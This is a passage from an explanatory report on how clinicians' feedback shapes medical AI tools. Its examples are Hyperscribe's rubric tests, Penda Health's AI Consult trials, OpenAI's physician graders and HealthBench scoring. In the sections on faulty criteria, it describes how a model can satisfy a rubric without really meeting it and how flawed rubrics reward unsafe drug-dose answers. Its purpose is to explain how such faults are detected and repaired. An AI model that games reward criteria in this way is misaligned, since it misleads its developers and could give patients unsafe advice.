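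Dai and colleagues acknowledge that some groups will report more readily than others. An organiser can treat the reports only as leads, check a selection of them, or assume a limit on how much reporting rates differ. The last option is convenient but risky. If the hospital with 50 comments about doses and 5 about surgical risks assumed that reporting rates differed at most threefold, it would conclude that wrong doses were at least 3.3 times as common, when in fact the two faults were equally common. The assumption needs evidence, and a random audit is the most direct way to get it.

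Repeated testing is another problem, because an organiser who runs an ordinary significance test every week will eventually get a false alarm. Sequential tests keep the overall chance of a false alarm below a set limit, however often someone checks the data. Dai and colleagues favour such methods, but say that adapting them to more complicated questions is still an open technical problem.

The San Francisco researchers analysed the comments retrospectively and set no threshold for action. A hospital could begin with a cruder rule than a sequential test. Medication errors drew about 14 comments per 10,000 notes in San Francisco, so the hospital might decide in advance that a pharmacist will check 100 random notes whenever the monthly rate reaches twice that. A false alarm would take up a few days of the pharmacist's time, which seems worthwhile to catch a dangerous change early.

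### Whether the vendor changed anything

Organisers of such schemes often cannot make a developer act, or even find out whether it has. The browser company Mozilla collected reports from volunteers about videos they regretted watching on YouTube, and found that the site's recommendations were disproportionately responsible. YouTube responded publicly, but according to Dai and colleagues it never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

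In the San Francisco study, Dai and colleagues do not report any reply from Abridge, change to the product or retraining. They list feedback to the vendor as something a hospital could do, but do not say that UCSF did it. The 22 compliments about "restless legs syndrome" slightly suggest that Abridge fixed an earlier error, since people seldom praise a spelling unless they have seen the tool get it wrong. But Abridge may have fixed the spelling for reasons other than the feedback, or the scribe may have been getting it right only some of the time. Dai and colleagues did not match comments to software versions, so the study cannot show which happened.

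## A medical note-taker revised after clinicians' comments

Canvas Medical sells electronic health record software and makes Hyperscribe, the AI scribe that works inside it. In April 2026 its staff and several clinicians published *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, which describes how they handled comments on the scribe. Unlike the San Francisco researchers, they traced complaints through to changes in the product.

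Hyperscribe processes a consultation in short segments as it happens. Speech-to-text software writes a transcript and labels the speakers. A language model then turns the transcript into instructions, such as to add a diagnosis. In two further steps, the model fills in the details of each instruction and produces an entry for the patient's chart. Hyperscribe can log the prompts and responses at every step, so engineers can find where an error began. It uses two commercial language models, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

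### From a comment to a change

Clinicians typed their comments into the software during or after real consultations. They left 107 between September and December 2025, and some comments fell into more than one group:

| Subject | Comments | Typical comment | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or thin chart entries | 42 | The treatment plan was one sentence long | A new way of detecting instructions, a new data format and customisable prompts |
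| Praise | 26 | Hyperscribe had become better at capturing medicines and allergies | None needed |
| Controls and workflow | 22 | The clinician could not stop a paused recording | Separate play, pause and stop buttons, and a status indicator |
| Too much or too little detail | 18 | The plan was almost a transcript of the conversation | Customisable prompts |
| Statements attributed to the wrong person | 8 | A father's psychiatric history appeared as the patient's | A new prompt and a new speech-to-text service |

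The clinician who reported that the note had attributed the father's psychiatric history to the patient thought the rest of that part of the note was nearly perfect. The error could still do harm, since a later doctor might choose drugs on the basis of an illness the patient never had. Engineers traced it to vague wording about recognising speakers in the prompt that turns the transcript into instructions. They rewrote that prompt to distinguish the patient, the clinician and family members, and did not change the prompts for the other steps. They also switched to a speech-to-text service that was better at telling speakers apart. Comments about misattribution then dropped to two.

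Because Canvas made both changes, we can't tell from the comments which one helped. Better speaker recognition would not obviously prevent this mistake, since the patient herself was speaking and the software had to work out that she was talking about her father. The new prompt may have helped with that. Clinicians who reviewed Hyperscribe's notes for a separate set of tests reported a similar mistake, in which it recorded a doctor's personal anecdote as part of the patient's history. Some of those notes may have come from versions from before the repair.

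Many comments did not lead to a repair. Staff could also ask the clinician for more information, explain that the product was working as designed, log a feature request, set up a customised version for one organisation, or open a longer investigation. The published breakdown lists only 19 outcomes, perhaps because one investigation could cover several comments. Six were product improvements and seven were "customer education", in which staff explained how the product worked.

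Five of those seven explanations concerned the level of detail in notes. The researchers argue that no level suits everyone, which is fair because specialties and billing rules differ. Canvas therefore lets users write their own prompt for each part of the note. Canvas Medical's *How to customize Hyperscribe prompts* gives an example prompt for a numbered plan that includes drug doses and follow-up instructions. Custom prompts give practitioners direct control over the product, but each user or organisation has to find and correct the problem for itself.

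The number of comments about a problem is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The researchers give "cross-patient data contamination" with an unclear cause as an example of a case that calls for a longer investigation. Even one such report deserves more attention than a dozen comments about the pause button.

### Why fewer complaints need not mean fewer errors

Between September and December, the share of comments reporting errors fell from 78.6% to 30.0%, and the share of positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. The researchers take this as evidence that their repairs worked.

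The monthly totals are unpublished, but the percentages fit 14 comments in September (11 reporting errors, two positive) and 20 in December (six reporting errors, nine positive). Multiples of those totals, such as 28 and 40, would also fit. If each comment were independent, chance would produce such a large change in the share of error reports little more than 1% of the time, even with the smaller totals. The change in the comments is therefore probably real.

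But these are percentages of comments, not of notes. If clinicians had sent the same 11 error reports in December as in September, along with 26 other comments, error reports would still have fallen to 30% of the total. The researchers also don't state how many consultations clinicians recorded each month, so even the number of complaints per consultation is unknown.

Reports can also fall because users become less likely to report problems. A clinician who has learned that the product is "working as designed" has little reason to report the same behaviour again, even if it still produces a bad note. Clinicians who gave up on Hyperscribe would stop complaining too. The researchers reply that comments kept arriving and that users began to ask for new features, which suggests that they had not lost interest. This is reasonable, but it applies only to users who were still commenting, who the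 researchers acknowledge may have been unusually engaged.

The drop in particular complaints is better evidence. After a release in November 2025, clinicians almost stopped commenting that plans had too little detail. Canvas had changed how Hyperscribe detects instructions partly to fix this problem, so the timing is consistent with the change having helped. But the live evidence doesn't include a comparison of the old and new versions on the same consultations.

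### Tests on 823 cases

Canvas did make such comparisons in separate tests. The researchers assembled 823 cases, each with a transcript and information from the patient's record. They took 736 from real consultations with 168 patients and generated the other 87. They ran seven versions of Hyperscribe on every case. Each version produced ten notes per case, half with OpenAI's models and half with Anthropic's.

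To score the notes, two clinicians independently wrote a rubric for each case. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure. A clinician read the case, compared three to five notes, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote criteria beginning with "Reward for" and gave each one a weight. A language model judged how far a note met each criterion, on a scale from 0 to 1, and software calculated the score:

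Score = 100 × (sum of weight × judgement) / (sum of weights)

Suppose a rubric gives completeness a weight of 5, avoiding repetition 3, and recording the father's illness under family history 4. A note that records the illness as the patient's but is otherwise perfect would score 100 × (5 + 3 + 0) / 12, or about 67%.

The researchers accepted a rubric only if it separated the clinician's best note from the worst. The language model scored each note three times, and the lowest score for the best note had to exceed the highest score for the worst. Canvas used the rubrics only to compare versions of its product, not as rewards in training.

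| Version | Main change | Median score | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (starting point) | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| 2 | Prompts and safeguards | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| 3 | Format of the structured data | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| 4 | Detecting instructions by section of the note | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| 5 | Newer foundation models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| 6 | Smaller models for simpler steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| 7 | Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

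Three rounds of changes to prompts and software left the median slightly lower. It then rose 11 points when Canvas switched to newer foundation models, the general-purpose models that Hyperscribe runs on. The researchers conclude that better models contributed more than changes to prompts or data formats.

For the typical note, this is probably right. But Canvas tested the new models only after making the other changes, and the revised prompts may have helped the new models more than the old models. To separate the two effects, Canvas would have had to run the new models with the original prompts as well.

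A median is also a poor measure of a fix that affects few cases. If Hyperscribe confused a patient's history with a relative's in one case out of fifty, eliminating the error would barely move the median. A median can also hide improvement among lower-scoring notes. The fourth version had the lowest median of the seven, but its lower quartile, the score that three quarters of notes reach or exceed, was higher than in the first three versions.

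The researchers do not report separate scores for attribution, so the tests don't show whether the new prompt fixed the misattribution of the father's psychiatric history. Canvas could check this directly by collecting transcripts in which patients discuss a relative's illness and running the old and new prompts on them with the same model.

### What the rubrics may have missed

A score of 95% does not mean that 95% of notes were safe. Some of the fifth version's scores must have been very low, because the standard deviation was about 28 points even though three quarters of the scores were at least 81%. For example, if one note in ten scored zero and the rest scored 95%, the standard deviation would be 28.5 points. Hyperscribe eventually completed 99.6% of the notes it attempted in the tests, so few of the low scores can have come from notes it failed to complete.

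A note can also score highly despite containing errors. All the weights are positive, so a note loses points only for failing a criterion that someone wrote. If the rubric in the worked example had no criterion about the father, a note that attributed his illness to the patient could score 100%. A note that listed the illness correctly under family history but also wrongly under the patient's own history could score 100% too, unless the clinician had written a criterion rewarding the absence of the second entry.

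The test for accepting rubrics may have removed some subtle ones, because a criterion about a small difference in wording is less likely to separate two notes consistently than one about a missing diagnosis. Clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, and a little over half passed. One reviewer described searching for "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the scoring system.

Clinicians found it especially hard to write criteria for treatment plans, including medication changes, follow-up appointments and orders for scans. One said the rubrics tended to be generic and missed the nuances of particular situations, mostly in treatment plans. Clinicians also struggled to write criteria for patients' emotions and for whether a statement concerned the patient or someone else. The problem with the father's history was of this last kind, so the tests may be weakest on an error that clinicians had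 already reported.

Shah and colleagues limited the rubrics to whether a note accurately recorded the consultation, so they did not cover the quality of the clinical reasoning or what happened to the patient afterwards. Live comments and rubrics revealed different faults. For example, the rubrics could not show that a clinician had trouble stopping a recording, because the test cases had no recording to stop.

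### The cost of clinicians' time

Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours on the rubrics over five months, including their training. They produced 3,108 accepted rubrics at an average of 17.7 minutes each, or about $29.50 each at $100 an hour. OpenAI's o3 model wrote 823 rubrics for about $14, or $0.02 each.

This comparison is not quite like for like. The clinicians' time included choosing the best and worst notes and checking that each rubric could tell them apart, while o3's rubrics did not go through that check. But the tests used only 1,646 of the clinicians' rubrics, so the cost per rubric used was closer to $56.

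Shah and colleagues checked whether o3's rubrics ranked notes as clinicians' rubrics did, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For the first four versions, two clinicians' rubrics agreed better with each other (median tau of 0.47 to 0.57) than a clinician's did with o3's (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three, agreement between clinicians fell to 0.38 to 0.43, while agreement with o3 was 0.42 to 0.46.

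Shah and colleagues attribute part of this convergence to the later notes' high scores, since ten nearly perfect notes are hard to rank, and the rest to improvement in the machine-written rubrics. But o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so only the notes changed between versions and the rubrics cannot have improved. The machine-written rubrics also matched a level of agreement that had just fallen, which is a weak reason to replace clinicians. Shah and colleagues sensibly recommend using both kinds of rubric.

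Clinicians' rubrics can be reused to score each new version of the note-taker, so clinicians do not have to read every note again. Generating and scoring the notes for each version cost about $3,600 in computing. For a company that updates its product often, the initial 919 hours may be worthwhile.

The researchers had an interest in the outcome. Four of the nine authors worked for Canvas and developed Hyperscribe, the other five served as clinician evaluators, and Canvas paid for the work on the rubrics. The researchers have arranged to release the de-identified cases and rubrics, and Hyperscribe's code is public, so outsiders will be able to repeat much of the testing, but they won't be able to check how staff sorted the 107 comments.

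### Penda Health's AI Consult

Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, also revised an AI tool in response to feedback from its users, and it kept a comparison group. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for a diploma instead of a medical degree. The tool, AI Consult, reviews what a clinical officer writes during a visit and points out possible errors.

In the first version, introduced in 2024, clinicians pressed a button to ask for advice. Some complained that the answers were too long, so Penda added a one-paragraph option, which accounted for 61% of uses over the following months. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians rated 31% of the responses and gave 99.5% of those a thumbs-up. In interviews, however, clinicians said the tool had recommended drugs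 that were unavailable in Kenya, and a few had seen it misidentify medicines, for example by classing a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. A developer who relied on the ratings would have seen almost no sign of these problems.

Some clinicians also did not ask for advice when they felt confident, even though the advice might have helped. Penda therefore introduced a second version in January 2025 that runs automatically. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

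*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how clinicians' reactions shaped this version. Penda had considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and would have had to take it back after a warning. Penda instead ran the checks when the clinician finished a section of the record. It also added the green mark because clinicians were waiting for warnings that never came. Early versions called for fuller medical histories than the clinics could realistically record, so Penda rewrote the prompt to be more lenient.

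After the launch, Penda collected comments through surveys and online discussions, which helped it stop the tool from asking for tests the clinics did not offer. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the tool had also raised alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that responses were arriving too late to be useful, a problem that testing had missed. Engineers reduced the average wait to under three seconds.

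About 13% of ratings were negative in the first two weeks, compared with 4–7% in later weeks. Clinicians rated only 12.5% of the responses, so this drop has much the same weakness as the change in Hyperscribe's comments.

### How clinicians changed, and what happened to patients

Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the others, it ran in "shadow mode", reviewing their notes and recording warnings without showing them. This let Korom and colleagues compare the two groups over the same weeks, with the same software reviewing both groups' notes.

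At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help them, and showed each clinician how their rate compared with others'. The figure fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The share of visits in which the first check of any section produced a red warning also fell, from 45% to 35%, but only among those who could see the warnings.

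If Penda had simply made the software more lenient, warnings would have fallen in both groups. The difference suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid some problems before the software flagged them. They may also have learned to write notes that triggered fewer warnings. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and Penda was judging these clinicians partly by the warnings they received.

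Independent physicians who rated a sample of visits, without knowing who had used the tool, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. This makes it unlikely that the clinicians had only learned to meet the software's criteria, although the physicians, like the software, judged care from the written record. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its staff were co-authors.

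A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients, whose clinicians had been randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others.

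The groups were split unevenly at some clinics, so the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians. The adjusted odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool.

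The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a modest improvement. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Expert reviewers found better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in the AI group. They also judged 42 of 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians' feedback had helped make a tool that improved their recorded work, but the trial did not show that patients recovered more often.

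### Whether any model's weights changed

Neither company reports training a model on its clinicians' comments. Canvas changed prompts, software, buttons and which models it used. Obong'o and colleagues say the first version of AI Consult used a model without fine-tuning, and Korom and colleagues describe the second as a general model with a detailed prompt. This approach lets a company replace the model without repeating any training. Canvas advertised the same flexibility in *The Age Old Battle of Healthcare* when it launched Hyperscribe.

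The model suppliers were also unlikely to train on data from ordinary use of either product. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* rule out such training, and OpenAI requires business customers to opt in, which neither Canvas nor Penda reports doing.

The weights behind both products did change, because the suppliers released new models. Penda moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and Canvas's largest measured improvement came with newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The published accounts do not connect those models' training with comments from Canvas's or Penda's clinicians.

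Feedback from Penda's clinicians could have reached model training indirectly, through the OpenAI staff who analysed the results and advised on the tool's further development. Those staff could have used what they learned to write training examples or tests for later models, but neither OpenAI's announcement nor the study describes this.

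## Physicians who write and grade training material at OpenAI

Clinicians commented on Hyperscribe and AI Consult, whose makers had not trained the underlying models. OpenAI trains its own models and recruits physicians to judge their answers. By June 2026, more than 260 physicians across 60 countries and 26 specialties had reviewed over 700,000 sample responses, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). That is an average of about 2,700 responses per physician. By comparison, 55 physicians in San Francisco commented on 467 notes in sixteen months.

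### What the physicians produce

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the fullest account of this work. OpenAI had a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, of whom more than 170 helped with mental health. Each of them did at least one of four tasks: writing ideal answers to prompts, analysing the model's responses, rating the safety of responses from different models, and giving general advice. OpenAI also asked outside experts to review its "taxonomies", detailed guides to the signs of a sensitive conversation and to good and bad responses. In one published example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model's reply acknowledges the fear, states plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests contacting a friend, a professional or a crisis line.

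How this material reaches the models is less clear. In January 2026 OpenAI stated that the physicians' feedback had "directly informed model training", without describing the method. In June it described the feedback only as a source of rubrics and criteria for measuring the models. Both statements may be true, because the same material can serve several purposes:

| Physicians' work | Use that OpenAI describes | Possible use in training |
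|---|---|---|
| Ideal answers | None specified | Examples for supervised fine-tuning, or the better answer in a preference pair |
| Safety ratings | Comparing new models with old ones | Labels for a reward model |
| Analyses of responses | None specified | Corrections to guides, rubrics or sample answers |
| Rubrics | Testing models | Scores that serve as rewards |
| Reviews of the guides | Teaching the model and tracking its behaviour | Instructions for the people or models that write and grade training answers |

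The last column is inference. Of the items in the table, OpenAI explicitly connects only the guides with teaching a model. Fine-tuning is the obvious use for ideal answers, since they take a long time to write and fine-tuning requires complete answers. But OpenAI could also keep them as a standard of comparison, as it did with a set of physician-written answers in 2026.

### How a rubric becomes a score

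HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of health conversations, scores answers against criteria weighted from −10 to +10 (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*). For example, suppose a doctor asks a model what dose of apixaban to give a patient who has stopped taking warfarin. A physician's rubric might give the answer 8 points for asking about the patient's kidney function and 5 for giving the right dose range, and subtract 9 for listing warfarin as a current medicine.

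As with Hyperscribe's rubrics, a language model usually judges the criteria and software calculates the score:

Score = (points for criteria met) / (positive points available), or zero if the result is negative

Here the positive points available are 8 + 5 = 13.

| Answer | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: asks about kidney function and gives the right range | 8 + 5 = 13 | 100% |
| B: only asks about kidney function | 8 | 62% |
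| C: does both, but lists warfarin as current | 8 + 5 − 9 = 4 | 31% |
| D: gives the right range, but lists warfarin as current | 5 − 9 = −4 | 0% |

Negative weights let a rubric penalise a harmful statement directly, which Hyperscribe's rubrics could not do. But because scores cannot fall below zero, Answer D receives the same score as a blank page, even though the blank page is safer. A developer could remove this floor in training so that the model receives a lower score for Answer D than for a blank page.

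*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to train a model on such scores. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the software subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. The average for the four answers above is 48%, so A is 52 points above average, B is 13 above, C is 17 below and D is 48 below. Training makes the model more likely to write A and B and less likely to write C and D.

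The result depends on the other answers in the group. If the model had produced C and three answers that scored zero, the average would be 8%, and C would be 23 points above it. Training would then make C more likely, even though it lists a drug that could make the patient bleed.

Long answers also have an advantage, because they have more chances to meet a criterion. HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 physician-written tasks, therefore deducts about 1.5 percentage points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

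### What a faulty criterion teaches a model

If the physician had forgotten the warfarin criterion, answers A and C would both score 100%, and training would reinforce them equally. If the first criterion had read "mentions kidney function", an answer could earn 8 points by saying kidney function is important, without asking about it. An outdated dose range would be worse, because 5 of the 13 points would go to the outdated dose instead of the correct one, and more training would make the model more reliably wrong. A doctor who later reported that the model gave the wrong dose would have found a fault in the rubric.

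Dai, Liu and colleagues built a system that tries to distinguish the two kinds of fault. One language model writes tasks and rubrics, and another, the learner, trains on them. Before training, an "adversary" model reads each rubric and writes the most useless answer it can that still meets the criteria. The same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't score at least 20 points higher, the system revises the task and its rubric, up to twice. During training, a separate model examines samples of the graded answers and decides whether the learner succeeded, failed a fair task, or was given a defective one. These verdicts influence how the system writes later tasks.

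One of the tasks concerned an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat who had fallen several times. The original rubric missed two errors. An answer could give the patient one point for age on a standard stroke-risk scale instead of two, and it could recommend a reduced dose of apixaban without the patient's weight or kidney results, at least one of which is needed to justify the reduction. After the system added criteria for both errors, the average reward for the learner's answers fell from 94% to 48%, because the old rubric had been giving credit for unsafe answers.

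Dai, Liu and colleagues collected 12,147 cases in medicine, law, finance and science in which the answer with the highest rubric score lost a comparison made without the rubric. In a third of the cases, the top-scoring answer contained wrong or unsafe statements that no criterion penalised. Ambiguous wording accounted for 29% of cases. In 14%, the answer key was wrong or outdated, or accepted only one option when several were defensible. In medicine, ambiguity was the most common fault, at 35%.

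These percentages come from rubrics that language models wrote, and a language model also classified the faults, so the proportions may differ in physicians' rubrics. Physicians probably make fewer factual mistakes, but they can still forget to penalise an error or write a vague criterion.

Better rubrics can make a large difference to training. A model with 27 billion weights initially scored 37.4% on HealthBench Professional. Training on unrepaired tasks and rubrics raised its score by 1.8 points, and training with the full system raised it by 14.2. The full system also adjusted the tasks to the model's weaknesses, which probably explains much of the gain. With a smaller model, adapting the tasks and rubrics raised the score from 42.4% to 50.6%, and adding the adversary raised it by another 2.7 points.

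### The mental-health update of October 2025

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to users in distress. The update included further training, so it changed the model's weights. OpenAI measured the results in three areas:

| Measure and baseline | Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
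| Undesired responses in expert grading, compared with GPT-4o | 39% fewer | 52% fewer | 42% fewer |
| Responses in real use that fell short of the guides (estimated), compared with the GPT-5 of August 15 | 65% fewer | 65% fewer | About 80% fewer |
| Compliance with the desired behaviour on automated tests, from the earlier GPT-5 to the new one | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

In the expert grading, psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. The baseline was GPT-4o, from the previous generation, so the decrease includes any improvement already present in GPT-5 before October. OpenAI reports only relative changes in this comparison, so a 39% decrease could mean that undesired responses fell from 50% to about 30%, or from 5% to about 3%.

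The production estimates have a more useful baseline, the version of GPT-5 released on August 15. But the relevant conversations are hard to find, because OpenAI estimates that only about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these messages and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. Out of a million messages, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so only about 8% of the flagged messages would be relevant. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably.

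The rise from 27% to 92% is the least representative of ordinary use, although it looks the most impressive. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that staff built the new tests around cases that existing models handled badly. Language models graded the answers. On the mental-health test, the failure rate fell by 90%, from 73% to 7%, compared with the estimated 65% fall in production.

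OpenAI used its guides both to teach the model and to judge its responses. Better scores in the production estimates and automated tests therefore show that the model follows the guides more closely, which is worthwhile if the guides are good. The scores do not show that people in distress were better off, and OpenAI did not report what happened to them.

These results also don't show how much the clinicians contributed. OpenAI changed several things besides the training: it moved some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, expanded access to crisis lines and added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI says its 65% figure for self-harm covers a period in which it introduced both the improved model and additional safeguards. The model also improved in areas where mental-health clinicians probably had little influence, such as requests about non-violent crime, where its test score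 rose from 72% to 80%. OpenAI has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the clinicians' work.

The update may have made the model's factual answers slightly less reliable. On a set of short factual questions, the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%, and accuracy fell from 46% to 44%. Nothing in the results suggests that the clinicians' work caused this.

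The tests continued to influence releases after October. OpenAI added the mental-health and emotional-reliance tests to its standard checks before releasing GPT-5.1, and it was still testing mental-health responses for an update to GPT-5.6 in August 2026. The tests are useful for catching regressions even if no clinician's answer is used in training.

Mental-health experts from the network later helped OpenAI change the product as well as the model. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries", which carry relevant facts from one conversation to another when there is a serious risk. The experts advised on when to create a summary and how long the model should take it into account, and OpenAI trained the model to use the summaries. In tests where the risk emerged over several conversations, safe responses with GPT-5.5 Instant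 improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These results again reflect several changes combined, and OpenAI does not give the starting rates.

### Health answers in 2026

The same difficulty affects OpenAI's health results from June 2026. OpenAI asked physicians to answer representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel reviewed 3,500 responses, comparing the physicians' answers with those of several models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models. The model was less likely, for example, to miss a warning sign or fail to ask the user a necessary question.

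In ChatGPT's real traffic, the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant during that time, so the comparison includes the change of model and everything that went into it. The flags come from an automated monitor and mark possible errors. Users may also have asked different questions in the two periods. OpenAI credits both general advances in its models and the physicians' evaluations, but does not say how much each contributed.

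### When experts disagree

The clinicians who graded the mental-health responses agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians agree on 75% of responses and each approves 70% of them. If each gave verdicts at random at that rate, both would approve 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the responses and both would reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. They would therefore agree on 58% by chance:

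κ = (0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.40

At the same approval rate, OpenAI's 71–77% agreement would give a kappa between 0.31 and 0.45. The actual value depends on how many responses each clinician approved, which OpenAI has not published. If each clinician approved half the responses, 75% agreement would give a kappa of 0.50.

A high automated score doesn't mean that every physician would agree with a model's responses. A model that followed one clinician's judgement perfectly could still fail to satisfy a colleague about a quarter of the time. Even if a model complied fully with OpenAI's guides, some experts would think some of its responses were wrong.

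Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of disagreement among physicians in HealthBench. They analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether a response met a particular criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Differences in strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and medical specialty also made little difference.

Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. When the medical question itself had no settled answer, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases. In the apixaban example, a grader who doesn't know the patient's kidney function may reject a standard dose that a colleague accepts. Adding the kidney function result to the prompt could settle that disagreement. But better prompts would not remove most disagreements, because these categories explained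 only about 3% of the variation.

A developer that needs one label per response can take a majority vote. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. Voting works less well when graders lack the same knowledge. If only one of the three knows about a dangerous drug interaction, the other two will outvote them. Voting also requires at least three graders, and 94.1% of the HealthBench cases had exactly two, so most disagreements were ties.

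Adjudication takes more time because the graders discuss the case or another expert decides it. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that HealthBench Professional uses several stages of adjudication by physicians. A good adjudicator may discover that both graders were reasonable and the prompt was incomplete, which a vote wouldn't reveal. But if the developer keeps only the final decision, engineers can't tell an easy case from one the experts disagreed on.

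The developer can also keep every clinician's verdict. Suppose two of three clinicians prefer answer A to answer B. If the developer records only that A won, training with the Bradley–Terry formula will keep pushing the two scores apart. If it records a two-thirds preference, the gap stops growing once A's score is about 0.69 higher, which corresponds to a 67% probability that A is preferred. The reward model's scores then reflect both the modest preference for A and the disagreement among experts.

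Borgohain and Mariathas favour keeping the full range of verdicts, so that a test can distinguish a wrong answer from one that a minority of physicians would accept. This seems right for questions of tone, or for how strongly to urge a worried person to see a doctor, but it is less suitable for a drug dose. If one of three graders has misremembered the dose, the developer should correct the mistake rather than train the model to give it a third of the weight.

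### Recruited experts and practitioners at work

Reports from practitioners who use ChatGPT in their jobs reach training much less directly. OpenAI offers a free version of ChatGPT to verified physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. Under the terms in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, the company does not train its models on content from this version.

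OpenAI does not train its models on data from ChatGPT for Teachers or the hospital version of ChatGPT by default, according to its privacy page for organisations. Companies that build their own software on OpenAI's models can opt in to sharing feedback, tests and fine-tuning data with it.

OpenAI's rules on training with patients' conversations have become more permissive. In the United States, people can connect their medical records to a personal ChatGPT account. When the feature launched in July 2026, OpenAI promised in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) not to train its foundation models on conversations that used those records, whatever the user's settings. Its *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on November 19, now allows OpenAI to use such conversations to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. OpenAI still does not train its foundation models on the connected records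 themselves.

As a result, a patient's correction may be used for training, but her doctor's more expert correction in ChatGPT for Clinicians cannot. OpenAI warns in its launch post that a medicine may remain on a connected record after someone stops taking it, and asks users to tell ChatGPT about such changes. If the warfarin patient did so, her conversation could become training data unless she had switched this off. There are good reasons to protect conversations at work, which often concern people who never agreed to share anything, but the rule also excludes corrections from people especially well qualified to make them.

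Recruited physicians avoid some of the problems with voluntary reports. They grade all the responses they receive, including good ones, so OpenAI can calculate how often a model fails. They are also looking for errors, and a second physician can check their verdicts. But OpenAI decides which conversations they see, and if the sample omits a common situation, even perfect grading will not show how the model handles it. The physicians also do not see what happens to a patient after the answer.

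OpenAI narrowed this gap before it launched ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026. Physician advisers tested the product in 6,924 conversations during their daily work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, Fierce Healthcare reported. The remaining 0.4% would be about 28 responses. Because these failures came up during actual work, they could be especially useful for training or testing, but OpenAI has not described what it did with them. The 99.6% figure also depends on physicians noticing errors, and many missed them in the simulation with AI-drafted messages.

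### Teachers, lawyers and other specialists

Google has published a clearer account of how human ratings changed a model for education. LearnLM is a version of its Gemini model trained to act more like a tutor. Teachers may want a tutor to follow instructions such as "do not give away the answer", even when a student asks for it. According to *LearnLM* (2024), Google first fine-tuned the model on conversations that each began with instructions about how to teach. It then asked raters to label how well sample responses followed such instructions. Google used those labels to train a reward model, which scored LearnLM's responses during reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning helped somewhat, but reinforcement learning was significantly more effective.

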